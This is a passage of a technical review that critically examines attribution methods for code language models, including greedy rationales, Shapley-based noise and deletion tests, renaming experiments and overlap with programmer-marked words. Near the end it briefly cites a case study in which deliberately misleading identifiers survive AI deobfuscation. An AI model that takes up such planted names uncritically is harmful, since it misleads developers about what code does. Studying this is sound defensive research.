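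$$r^{(k+1)} = r^{(k)} \cup \{j^*\}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j \notin r^{(k)}} P(w_t \mid r^{(k)}, w_j).$$

Suppose the target is the `None` that the model writes after `return` in the `longest` function (the probabilities here are invented). Of all single tokens, `return` might raise the probability of `None` the most, to 0.08. Adding the word "None" from the docstring might then raise it to 0.3, and adding "empty" might raise it to 0.6. If `None` is now the model's most likely next token, the search stops, and the rationale is `return`, "None" and "empty".

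One of these tokens comes from the model's own output. CodeQ searches everything before the target, so its rationales mix the effects of the prompt with those of the code the model has already generated.

If either the function's name or the summary sentence would be enough, the greedy search, unlike leave-one-out, picks whichever helps slightly more and may never add the other. A token's absence from a rationale is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use it. The search can also miss two tokens that help only together, because neither raises the probability alone. The rationale is then larger than necessary, although Khati and colleagues describe it as the smallest sufficient set.

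### Retraining the model on partial inputs

Khati and colleagues retrained codeparrot-small on partial inputs because, in the early rounds of the greedy search, the model has to predict the next token from only one or two scattered words. Without the retraining, its probabilities could be close to meaningless. They trained it for 60,000 more steps, randomly dropping half the tokens.

The retraining may also change what the model depends on, because training with half the input often missing rewards the use of any clue that remains. If the original codeparrot-small relied mostly on function names, the retrained one may have learned to rely on docstrings and variable names as well. Its rationales would then reflect dependencies that the original did not have.

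One could check this by giving both models the same complete prompts and comparing their most likely tokens and probabilities. Nearly identical results would be reassuring, though two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. A stronger check would be to delete the rationale tokens from the full prompt and see whether the original model's prediction changes as much as the retrained model's. Khati and colleagues report neither comparison.

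The problem does not arise if developers use the retrained model itself. That may be the case for BART-large, the other model in the study. Khati and colleagues trained it to write Java tests with some words dropped from its inputs, so the same training prepared it for both the task and the search. But a developer who wants to understand a commercial model cannot retrain it, and cannot assume that a retrained substitute works the same way.

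### The cost of the search

Khati and colleagues chose greedy rationales over KernelSHAP partly because of the cost. They put KernelSHAP at $2p + 2048$ evaluations of the model for a prompt of $p$ tokens, which is 3,048 for 500 tokens. A greedy search that selects $t$ tokens needs about $t \times p$. It tries $p$ tokens in the first round, $p - 1$ in the second and so on, for an exact total of

$$tp - \frac{t(t-1)}{2}.$$

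With 500 tokens, the greedy search takes 2,985 evaluations to find a rationale of six tokens, just under the figure for KernelSHAP, and 3,479 to find a rationale of seven. It therefore needs fewer evaluations than KernelSHAP only for rationales of up to six tokens. The paper's example, which explains why a model predicted `else`, has a rationale of at least seven.

Whether the greedy search needs less computation depends on the length of the prompt. With a 100-token prompt, it needs less for up to 25 selected tokens, so it suits short benchmark prompts. With 5,000 tokens, it loses this advantage at the third selected token.

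The number of evaluations is also only a rough measure of how much computation each method needs. Most greedy evaluations involve only a few tokens, so each could be much faster than a KernelSHAP evaluation of a long prompt. But the greedy search starts again for every generated token, while KernelSHAP can explain the probability of a whole function at once. Users can also change KernelSHAP's setting of 2,048 extra evaluations. Kou and colleagues ran SHAP with only 50 altered prompts per explanation, which takes far less computation but probably gives noisy scores.

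### Does codeparrot-small rely on shallow syntax?

Khati and colleagues applied CodeQ to codeparrot-small with four kinds of prompt, ranging from a signature with part of the body to a docstring alone. Their main conclusion is that the model relies on shallow syntax far more than on the logic of the program. The evidence is how often each category of token appears in the rationales. For prompts with a signature and part of the body, the figures include these:

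| Category | Average count | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 180,000 | 0.063 |
| Expressions | 117,000 | 0.060 |
| Structural | 69,100 | 0.064 |
| Punctuation | 36,600 | 0.058 |
| Conditionals | 328 | 0.070 |
| Loops | 261 | 0.092 |
| Exceptions | 43 | 0.187 |

The counts do not support the conclusion, because they partly reflect how common each category is in code. A function with one loop may contain dozens of brackets, commas and names. If a model picked earlier tokens at random, brackets would still appear in its rationales far more often than `for`. A fairer measure would divide the number of times loop tokens appear in rationales by the number of loop tokens available.

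The median probabilities, by contrast, are higher for loops and exceptions than for structural tokens or punctuation, which could mean that the model rarely uses loop tokens but depends on them more when it does. This evidence is also weak because exceptions appear only 43 times on average, and that number varies widely between trials. If the recorded value is the probability after adding a token, it also depends on which tokens the search had already chosen and how predictable the target was.

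The categories fit the conclusion poorly. Khati and colleagues cite the high count of structural tokens as a sign of shallow syntax, but they classify those tokens as "semantic", along with loops and conditionals. The largest category in the table is errors, which presumably contains text that the parser could not fit into a valid program. Such errors would be unsurprising for prompts that stop partway through a function.

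CodeQ also measures how strongly each category of earlier token influences each category of generated token. Khati and colleagues report that generated loop tokens depend mainly on earlier loop tokens, but their published figures contradict this. When the prompt contains a signature and part of the body, earlier loop tokens have an influence of 0.069 on new ones, compared with 0.088 for punctuation. With each of the other three kinds of prompt, some other category also influences new loop tokens more than earlier loop tokens do.

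The same pattern does hold for assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false. With every prompt, earlier assertion tokens influence new ones more than any other of the ten published categories does. The influence is 0.41 when the prompt contains a signature and part of the body, and between 0.26 and 0.33 with the other prompts.

When the prompt contains only a docstring, the strongest influence is that of assertions on exceptions (0.49). Khati and colleagues present this as a sign that the model adapts its reasoning to the prompt. But a prompt without code normally contains no assertions, so the model must have written these itself. The score therefore measures how parts of the generated code depend on each other, not which parts of the docstring mattered.

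The results for BART-large are easier to interpret because this model processes its input separately from its output, so CodeQ can score the input alone. When the model wrote a Java test, the method under test had an average influence of 0.5, compared with 0.22 for the signatures of other methods and 0.14 for the class name. This order is plausible, since a test has to call the method and check its result. However, when Khati and colleagues sampled the tests 30 times, the average length fell from 83 tokens in the first trial to about 47 in the last. Independent samples should not get steadily shorter, so the influence averages may combine trials that are not comparable.

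## Testing whether the scores reflect the model's behaviour

A programmer can check generated code by running tests, but there are no known correct values for checking attribution scores. If a method gives the tie rule in the `longest` prompt a score of 10%, nobody can compare that with the true figure, which could only come from the model's own computation. People cannot yet interpret that computation well enough to find it.

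Researchers test the scores against controlled changes to the prompt. They can add text that leaves the output unchanged and check that it scores low, or delete the highest-scoring parts and check that the output changes a lot. A more independent test is to change one kind of information, such as the names in a program, and measure the effect on the output without using any attribution method.

### Adding text that should not matter

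Horovicz and Goldshmidt ran an early noise test on TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and comparing the average scores of the real and inserted words. The gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to assign the scores. Random scores, which cannot distinguish real words from inserted ones, produced a gap of 0.017, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap may be chance or a side effect of the averaging. They also report no check that the inserted words left the output unchanged. If a word did change the response, a high score for it would have been correct.

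Vitale and colleagues added that check when they tested FeatureSHAP:

1. Divide the prompt into segments and insert an extra segment of similar length at a random position.
2. Run the model with and without the extra segment. Keep the prompt only if the two outputs are identical, character for character.
3. Score the enlarged prompt and record the share that goes to the extra segment, which they call the noise score.

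In the first test, the extra segment was one of 20 nonsense sentences written by GPT, such as "Zebras navigate labyrinthine caves using sonar echoes that humans cannot perceive". In the second, it came from another prompt in the same benchmark. A task about strings might gain an instruction to implement binary search, for example. The prompts came from BigCodeBench for code generation and CodeSearchNet for summarisation. The table shows the mean noise scores, where lower is better:

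| Task and model | Nonsense: FeatureSHAP | Nonsense: random | Other task: FeatureSHAP | Other task: GPT-5-mini | Other task: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.011 | 0.168 | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.157 |
| Generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.021 | 0.161 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.170 |
| Generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.010 | 0.167 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| Generation, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.029 | 0.180 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.163 |
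| Summarisation, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.049 | 0.173 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.163 |
| Summarisation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.021 | 0.194 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.180 |
| Summarisation, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.017 | 0.194 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.166 |
| Summarisation, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.034 | 0.181 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.190 |

FeatureSHAP's median noise score was zero in all 16 cases. TokenSHAP's mean scores, summed over the tokens of the extra segment, ranged from 0.041 to 0.123. The random scores are easy to beat. They add up to one, so each of the six segments gets 0.17 on average.

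The test also doesn't measure how accurate the scores for the real segments are. A method could give the zebra sentence a score of zero, rank the other segments in the wrong order and still get a perfect noise score. Vitale and colleagues evaluate only the extra segment because they cannot establish that any other segment had no influence.

### Why leave-one-out scoring passes the noise test

The check on the output also creates a problem, because it can determine the added sentence's score in advance. Suppose the model writes the same function for the `longest` prompt with and without the zebra sentence. Deleting the sentence restores the original prompt, which the researchers already know gives the same output, so the similarity is 1 and the sentence's leave-one-out score is 0. No segment can score lower, because no output can be more similar than an identical one. If the software then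 rescales the scores by subtracting the lowest one, the sentence gets exactly 0%.

When applied to leave-one-out, the noise test repeats the comparison the researchers used to select the prompts. It can reveal faulty software or variation between runs, but it can hardly reveal an unfaithful method.

The test would be more informative with exact Shapley values. *llmSHAP* (2025) explains that a segment is guaranteed a Shapley value of zero if adding it to every combination of the other segments changes nothing. The filter checks only the complete prompt, where all the other segments are present. With seven segments, the other six form 64 combinations, and the one the filter checks has a seventh of the weight in the Shapley formula.

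Noise could matter in the remaining combinations. For example, a prompt might contain one real segment and the zebra sentence. An empty prompt might give a similarity of 0, while the zebra sentence alone might lead the model to write a function with a similarity of 0.1, because any two Python functions share words such as `def` and `return`. The sentence's exact Shapley value would be half of 0.1, or 0.05. That score would be correct, even though it is close to the highest of FeatureSHAP's mean noise scores.

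Vitale and colleagues mention both exact Shapley values and a sampling ratio of 0, which amounts to leave-one-out. They much more likely used leave-one-out in their validation experiments, because in the journal version they give 0 as the ratio for those experiments and cite the results as evidence that a low ratio is enough for competitive attribution quality.

The cost measurements also point to leave-one-out. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which applies a similar sampling scheme to the tools of an AI agent, puts the number of combinations for $n$ parts and a sampling ratio of $\rho$ at about

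$$n + \rho\,(2^n - n - 1).$$

With seven segments, a ratio of 1 gives 127 combinations and a ratio of 0 gives 7. FeatureSHAP tried roughly seven per code-generation prompt, which is in line with a ratio of 0.

Leave-one-out could produce the means slightly above zero. Some may come from variation between runs, which greedy decoding does not fully prevent. They may also come from how the software scores prompts where no deletion changes the output. If it splits the score equally among the parts, the noise gets about a sixth.

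The filter also biases the comparison against TokenSHAP. FeatureSHAP deletes the whole zebra sentence, which is known to be harmless because the filter checks for this. TokenSHAP deletes one token at a time, which leaves a broken sentence about caves and sonar in the prompt. The filter does not ensure that the output stays the same after these partial deletions. Some of TokenSHAP's higher noise score may come from the design of the test rather than from a weakness in scoring tokens.

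### Asking a language model for the scores

In the second noise test, Vitale and colleagues also asked GPT-5-mini to assign the scores. It received the prompt, the model's output and the list of segments, and had to divide a total score of 1 among the segments. FeatureSHAP had the lower mean in five of the eight cases and GPT-5-mini in three. In statistical tests on the individual prompts, FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six cases, and there was no significant difference in the other two.

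One of those six was summarisation with GPT-4.1-nano, where FeatureSHAP had the higher mean. It gave most of the inserted segments a score of exactly zero but gave a few of them high scores, while GPT-5-mini's median was 0.02. The difference between 0 and 0.02 hardly matters to a developer, and subtracting the lowest score could by itself produce the exact zeros. A few high scores for irrelevant text could be more misleading.

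GPT-5-mini never saw how the output changed when a segment was missing. It could do well simply by noticing that a sentence about binary search does not belong in a task about strings. Its instructions encouraged this by describing a high score as meaning that a segment is "more essential for understanding what the code does". Vitale and colleagues make a similar point in favour of FeatureSHAP, whose scores do come from the model's responses. But the point also counts against the test, because if an attributor with no information about what the model depended on can match FeatureSHAP, a low noise score is weak evidence of faithfulness.

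### Most prompts failed the filter

The published sample sizes, divided by BigCodeBench's 1,140 prompts and the 846 in the cleaned version of CodeSearchNet, show what share of each benchmark reached the noise test:

| Task and model | Nonsense sentence | Segment from another task |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 21% | 10% |
| Generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 35% | 18% |
| Generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 30% | 13% |
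| Generation, GPT-4.1-nano | 11% | 5% |
| Summarisation, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 19% | 14% |
| Summarisation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34% | 22% |
| Summarisation, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 24% | 17% |
| Summarisation, GPT-4.1-nano | 26% | 17% |

The researchers also left out prompts with more than 12 segments, which made up only about 13% of BigCodeBench and 6% of CodeSearchNet. Among the remaining prompts, the extra segment changed the output for roughly 60% in the best case, and for about 95% when GPT-4.1-nano received a segment from another programming task.

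These figures overstate how badly irrelevant text affects the models. A different variable name or one reworded comment counts as a change, and changes like these are more likely in long outputs. That may be why GPT-4.1-nano's output stayed the same far more often for short summaries than for whole functions. Vitale and colleagues don't report running the same prompt twice as a control, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. An instruction from another task also isn't clearly irrelevant, because trying to follow it is arguably a correct response to the prompt.

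Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) measured correctness instead of wording. They inserted a block of dead code, which doesn't change what a program does, and asked models whether a description matched the program. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 64.0%, but Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and GPT-4o-mini each lost less than one percentage point. Irrelevant text may often change how a model words its output without making the answer worse.

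Still, the wording matters for attribution because comparators such as CodeBLEU measure it. Part of a segment's score may therefore come from the disturbance rather than the segment's meaning. Researchers could estimate that part by measuring how much nonsense sentences change the output on average, and treat segment scores below that level as indistinguishable from zero.

Keeping the discarded prompts could also make the noise test harder to pass, because a method would have to detect influence as well as its absence. When the zebra sentence changes the output, a faithful method should give it a score above zero, and a larger score for a larger change. Researchers could also plant an instruction that visibly affects the code, such as a request to call the result `zebra`, and check that the instruction scores high when `zebra` is the explanation target.

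### Deleting the highest-scoring parts

In a deletion test, the researcher deletes the segment with the highest score and measures how much the output changes, then deletes the second-highest as well and measures again, and so on. If the ranking is good, a plot of the change against the amount of deleted text rises quickly, because the segments that matter most are deleted first.

With the invented similarities for the `longest` prompt without its tie rule, two opposite rankings give these results:

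| Order of deletion | Change after one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sentence, signature, empty-list rule | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Empty-list rule, signature, summary sentence | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |

Unlike a noise test, this test can show that leave-one-out underrates redundant segments. For example, if the signature and the summary sentence are redundant, deleting both might change the output by 0.9, while deleting the empty-list rule changes it by 0.1. Leave-one-out ranks the rule first, so deleting segments in its order gives cumulative changes of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, an average of 0.4. Shapley values rank the rule last, which gives changes of 0, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.63. But a researcher who stopped after one deletion would conclude that leave-one-out was better. That result is inevitable if the test uses the same comparator as the scores, because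 leave-one-out by definition ranks first the segment whose deletion changes the output most.

*CafGa*, an interactive tool for explaining language models, draws deletion curves for segments the user has chosen. It also draws insertion curves, which start from an empty prompt and add the highest-scoring segments first. In the redundant example, the insertion curve for the Shapley ranking would rise immediately, because either segment is enough by itself.

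Monteiro Paes and colleagues used deletion curves to evaluate MExGen on news articles, which the models had to summarise, and on short passages with questions. They measured the area under each curve until 20% of the tokens were gone. A larger area means a better ranking, but only for the same model, data and comparator. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, a method from the SHAP software library that scores spans of tokens. Some of the areas were:

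| Model and data | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, XSUM news | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, XSUM news | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| Flan-UL2, CNN/Daily Mail news | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Flan-T5-Large, SQuAD questions | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SQuAD questions | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

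MExGen's methods beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset tested, all except Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail. PartitionSHAP had at least as many model runs, so having fewer runs can't explain its lower scores, although its different way of dividing the text might. For DistilBART on XSUM, C-LIME also beat ordinary LIME with the same segments and the same number of runs, which supports deleting only a few segments at once.

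Leave-one-out was at most about 10% behind the best method. This could mean that redundancy was rare in these texts, or the 20% limit may have stopped the test before it deleted both of two redundant sentences. This limit would make a short code prompt an even weaker test. With only four or five segments of similar length, 20% of the tokens is about one segment, and no other method can beat leave-one-out on the first deletion.

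The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because deletion both produces and tests the scores. If deletion creates unusual prompts that make the model behave unusually, the error affects both steps. The comparator can add to this circularity, since Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that a ranking generally did best when the test used the comparator that had produced it. They partly addressed this by mixing comparators. For DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, C-LIME with BERTScore could still beat PartitionSHAP when the test measured the original output's probability, even though PartitionSHAP's scores came from that probability.

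The choice of comparator still affected the scores a good deal. Scores based on BERTScore and on the model's own probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.58 for DistilBART on XSUM and about 0.47 for Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD. Scores based on the model's own probabilities did best when the deletion test used a different comparator from the one that produced the scores. But when Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which explanations better showed how DistilBART had produced its summaries, 57% chose those based on BERTScore and 35% chose those based on probabilities. People can therefore judge one explanation more faithful even when another does better in a deletion test.

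### Models' explanations of themselves

A developer could skip attribution methods and simply ask the model which parts of the prompt it used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V3 and Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct. After writing a summary, each model received the article's segments with numbered tags and had to list the tags in order of importance. They then put these rankings through the same deletion test as MExGen's:

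| Model and data | Comparator | C-LIME | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3, XSUM | Output probability | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| Granite-3.3, XSUM | BARTScore | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, XSUM | BARTScore | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| Granite-3.3, CNN/Daily Mail | Output probability | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| Granite-3.3, CNN/Daily Mail | BARTScore | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, CNN/Daily Mail | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 |

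BARTScore measures how likely a separate model is to write the original summary, given the new one. C-LIME's ranking was better than the model's own every time, but the gap was small for DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail, where the model's own ranking tied with leave-one-out. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than Granite-3.3, so more capable models may be better at producing such rankings. The results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

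These self-explanations did worse than deletion-based scores, whereas GPT-5-mini roughly matched FeatureSHAP in the noise test. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models and tasks differ and GPT-5-mini was explaining other models. But they fit the idea that finding an out-of-place sentence is easier than ranking the relevant ones. A deletion test of FeatureSHAP and GPT-5-mini on the same code prompts would test this idea directly, but Vitale and colleagues did not run one.

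### Changing the names in a program

Renaming avoids some of the circularity of deletion because it leaves a complete, working program. Shen and colleagues used it to study "lexical superstition", a model's tendency to rely on the words in names over what the code does. Their two main replacements were placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, which removed the information in the names, and names from an unrelated program, which were misleading. The renamed programs behaved exactly as before.

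In one task, the models had to summarise functions from CodeSearchNet. In another, they had to complete HumanEval functions from the signature and the first lines of the body, without the docstring. The table shows the share of functions completed correctly and the ROUGE-L score of the summaries, which measures their overlap in wording with a reference description:

| Model | Completion: original names | Placeholders | Misleading | Summaries: original names | Placeholders | Misleading |
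|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9% | 65.4% | 55.5% | 18.8 | 15.0 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 58.3% | 40.9% | 17.8 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 89.4% | 57.5% | 19.9 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 83.9% | 73.2% | 17.8 | 14.4 | 13.7 |

In code completion, replacing names with placeholders lowered performance by at most about four points and improved it for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, while misleading names lowered it by 11 to 29 points. The models mostly didn't need informative names, but wrong names often misled them. An attribution method that removes names would therefore tend to give names low scores, and one that replaces them with other names would give them high scores. In summarisation, placeholders did well over half as much damage as misleading names, so the missing information itself mattered more.

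The drops for misleading names came at least partly from models following what the names meant. In one completion task, the original function computed a mean absolute deviation, and the first line of its body calculated the average. When the function was renamed `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote code that counted even and odd numbers. Shen and colleagues also asked models to choose between a correct description of a program and a description of the program that supplied the misleading names. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 chose correctly 99% of the time with the original names and with placeholders, but only 79% of the time with misleading names. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 93% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

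However, ROUGE-L is a crude measure of summaries. When Shen and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in each program, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries still scored 15.0, the same as when the tokens stayed in order but placeholders replaced the names. A summary can evidently get much of its score by mentioning the right topic.

To compare kinds of names, they changed one randomly chosen name in each program. The average ROUGE-L score was 16.8 after changing the function's name, 18.5 after changing a parameter and 19.0 after changing a local variable. Changing the function's name gave the lowest score even though that name appeared only 1.1 times per program on average, compared with 3.3 times for a parameter. A high attribution score for the line that contains the function's name is therefore plausible for summaries. They do not say which model produced the ROUGE-L averages.

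Names mattered much less when the answer was clear from the code. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to identify a variable's type when nearby code made it clear. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

Le and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o's summaries of Python classes got much worse without informative names, also asked models to predict what a program would output when run. This task should not require names, but removing them made the predictions worse on both datasets. It may therefore be hard to rule out a dependence on names from the nature of the task alone.

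*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study of Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructing readable code from deliberately obscured programs. Wrong but plausible names survived in the reconstructed code. Although this task is neither code generation from a docstring nor summarisation, the result suggests that misleading names can also be a problem for newer models.

Shen and colleagues' results are also relevant to CodeQ, whose explanations come from a model retrained on partial inputs. When they trained small models to summarise code with every name replaced by a placeholder, the ROUGE-L gap between code with original names and code with placeholders shrank from 5.9 points to 1.6 for CodeT5, and from 8.6 to 2.9 for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Hiding information during training can therefore change how much a model depends on it. CodeQ hides random tokens instead of names, so the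 effect may be different, but these results strengthen the concern that its rationales describe the retrained model and not the original.

### Comparing scores with interventions

Experiments on docstrings and signatures offer further checks on attribution scores. Yang and colleagues found that the five open models they tested scored far lower on HumanEval when the docstring was missing than when the function's name became `foo`. For those models, a faithful method should usually give the docstring as a whole a higher score than the name. Akli and colleagues found that vague names hurt DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B more than a vague docstring did, and the opposite for StarCoder2-15B. On the same prompts, names should therefore tend to score higher for DeepSeek-Coder than for StarCoder2. If a method ranks names and docstrings the same way for both models, its scores probably reflect the prompt's text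 more than either model's behaviour.

In their work on lexical superstition, Shen and colleagues measured the effects of renaming but computed no attribution scores to compare with them. Vitale and colleagues computed scores in the FeatureSHAP study but left such interventions to future work. They propose removing or altering segments, or changing the model's internal activations, to check that high-scoring segments really matter.

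The published averages are not enough for this comparison, because attribution scores describe single outputs and benchmark averages can hide repairs and failures that cancel out, as in Akli and colleagues' LiveCodeBench results. Researchers would have to score the signature in each prompt, rename the function, regenerate the code and check whether behaviour changed most in the functions with the highest signature scores.

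The type-inference task could provide a second check. If a method gives a variable's name a high score when the model summarises a function, the name's score should usually fall when the same model only has to identify the variable's type from the surrounding code.

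## Comparing explanations of code generation with the words programmers mark

Studies of developer agreement compare attribution scores with the parts of a prompt that programmers mark before seeing any scores, whereas deletion tests compare the scores with a model's behaviour. For code generation, most of the evidence comes from Kou and colleagues, who compared six models with two programmers. They call every attribution score "model attention", even when the method that produced it does not use attention weights.

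### Which words the programmers marked

Kou and colleagues used all 1,138 tasks in HumanEval and MBPP. Two of the researchers, each with more than five years of Python experience, marked the words and phrases in every description that they considered important for solving the task. They began with 20 descriptions, working separately, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa measures agreement between two people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on four kinds of important word:

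- Properties, such as "all", "first" or "closer", made up 45.2% of the marked words in the finished dataset.
- Operators, such as "sort" or "compare", made up 27.2%.
- Conditionals, such as the phrase after an "if" or "when", made up 25%.
- Data types, such as "string" or "list", made up 2.6%.

With this list, their kappa was 0.72 on the rest of HumanEval and 0.73 on MBPP. A third programmer, who had not taken part before, marked the HumanEval tasks independently. Agreement among all three was 0.64 on a version of kappa for more than two people. The whole job took 192 person-hours. Descriptions averaged 29.6 words, of which the programmers marked an average of seven.

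An attribution method can't be expected to match the marks much better than another programmer does, so the kappas set a practical upper limit. Programmers who had not agreed on the four categories beforehand might match each other less well than these two did.

### Measuring the overlap

Five of the six models were open, with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters, and the sixth was GPT-4. Kou and colleagues scored the words in twelve ways. Six methods used attention weights, four used gradients, and two, SHAP and BERT masking, altered the prompt. SHAP deletes tokens. BERT masking replaces one token at a time with a prediction from BERT, an older language model, and uses BLEU to measure how much the regenerated code differs. Only these two methods work on GPT-4.

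The methods give every token a score, but the programmers only marked words or left them unmarked, so the researchers compared the marked words with each method's 5, 10 or 20 highest-scoring tokens. Precision is the share of the words selected by the method that the programmers had marked. Recall is the share of the marked words that the method selected. The F1 score combines the two.

For example, the docstring of `longest` has 23 words. Suppose programmers marked seven of them: "longest", "string", "several", "tie", "first", "empty" and "None". If a method's top five words were "longest", "string", "None", "in" and "them", three of the five would be among those marked. The precision would be 3/5, or 60%, the recall 3/7, or 43%, and the F1 score 50%.

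The other measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the share of words on which the programmers and the method disagree, and $D_e$ is the share expected if both had picked as many words as they actually did, but at random. In the example they disagree on six of the 23 words, or 26%. Chance would give about 39%, so alpha is 0.34.

These are the averages for the five open models:

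| Method | F1: top 5 | F1: top 10 | F1: top 20 | Alpha: top 5 | Alpha: top 10 | Alpha: top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Gradients (four methods) | 37.5–38.3% | 46.0–47.9% | 48.0–49.2% | 0.20–0.22 | 0.28–0.31 | 0.22–0.24 |
| Attention weights (six methods) | 24.4–33.2% | 39.8–47.2% | 50.3–51.4% | 0.00–0.12 | 0.14–0.27 | 0.22–0.24 |

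Kou and colleagues conclude that the models consistently attend to different words than programmers do, and that BERT masking comes closest to the programmers. They write that it leads on both measures at five and at ten words, but in their own averages all four gradient methods have a higher alpha than BERT masking at ten words.

### How much agreement chance would produce

The study compares the methods with each other but not with random choice. The programmers marked an average of 7 of 29.6 words, so about 24% of randomly chosen words would be marked. Both methods do better than that. About 33% of SHAP's top ten words were marked. For BERT masking, the figure was about 41% on the open models and 37% on GPT-4.

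But 24% is probably too low a standard, because the share of marked words differs so much between the two benchmarks. In an earlier version of the study, *Is Model Attention Aligned with Human Attention?*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 93 words in a HumanEval description, of which 10 to 13 were marked. The overall averages then imply that an MBPP description has about 19 words, of which about six are marked. Random choice would therefore have a precision of about 32% on MBPP and 11 to 14% on HumanEval. Six out of seven tasks come from MBPP, so the average over all tasks is about 30%.

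The published figures seem to be averages over tasks. If the researchers had pooled all the words, precision at five words would be 7/5, or 1.4 times, the recall, but it is about 1.2 times the recall for both SHAP and BERT masking. SHAP's 33% is barely better than the 30% expected from guessing.

Random guessing would do better still if it skipped the opening words. All five MBPP descriptions that Kou and colleagues print as examples of errors begin with some form of "Write a function". Picking at random from the 15 words after the first four would give a precision of about 40% on MBPP and 36% overall. BERT masking is only a few percentage points better than that at ten words, but it is clearly better at five words, where its precision is 49% to 52%.

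The comparison at 20 words is almost uninformative, because an average MBPP description has only about 19 words. When a description has fewer than 20 words, a method selects all of them, including the marked ones. Most methods have a recall above 80%, and BERT masking reaches 90%. If every MBPP description were that short, random choice would have a recall of about 89% across the two benchmarks. Some are longer, so the true figure for random choice is lower, but probably not by much. The ratio of precision to recall for SHAP and BERT masking also implies that their "top 20" contained only about 15 or 16 words on average.

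### What the scores say about the models

With SHAP and BERT masking, agreement with programmers hardly varies between models. At five words, BERT masking's precision is between 49% and 52% on all five open models, although the best of them solved 23.7% of the tasks and the worst 3.6%. SHAP's precision is between 33% and 35% on all six models. One would expect more variation if agreement with programmers revealed how a model processes a task.

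Some of this agreement may come from BERT rather than the code model. BERT can usually predict a missing "the" or "of", so it replaces the word with itself, the prompt stays the same, and the word gets a low score whatever the code model does. It can't easily predict "largest" or "ascending". BERT masking would therefore give higher scores to content words, which are also the words that programmers mark.

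GPT-4 is the exception. With BERT masking, it agreed with the programmers least of the six models, with an alpha of 0.04 at five words. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may have developed their own way of reasoning about tasks. But with SHAP, GPT-4 had the highest F1 score of the six at ten words, 42.9% against 40.9% to 42.0% for the others. A difference in reasoning should not disappear when the researcher changes the attribution method. Variation between GPT-4's runs could also explain the low agreement, since it would add noise to every score and push agreement towards chance.

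Attention weights vary far more between models. Only 6.5% of the top five tokens in the first layer of GPT-J-6B were ones that programmers had marked, which is well below chance. This layer must systematically give more weight to tokens that programmers ignore, perhaps punctuation. The best match in the study also came from attention weights, those in the last layer of CodeParrot-1.5B as it processed the description. Their alpha was 0.48 at ten words, about two-thirds of what the programmers reached with each other. CodeParrot was also the weakest model, solving 3.6% of the tasks, and its agreement with programmers did not help it write correct code.

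### The 2023 version ranked the methods differently

The earlier version of the study used the same twelve methods and found something quite different. In Kou and colleagues' 2023 results, SHAP agreed with programmers best, BERT masking came second, and the gradient and attention methods were close to zero. The table compares some results at ten words. The 2023 version reports recall and Cohen's kappa, which is on a similar scale to alpha:

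| Model and method | 2023: recall | 2023: kappa | 2024: recall | 2024: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B, SHAP | 26.8% | 0.13 | 54.9% | 0.17 |
| CodeGen-2.7B, BERT masking | 20.8% | 0.10 | 68.9% | 0.27 |
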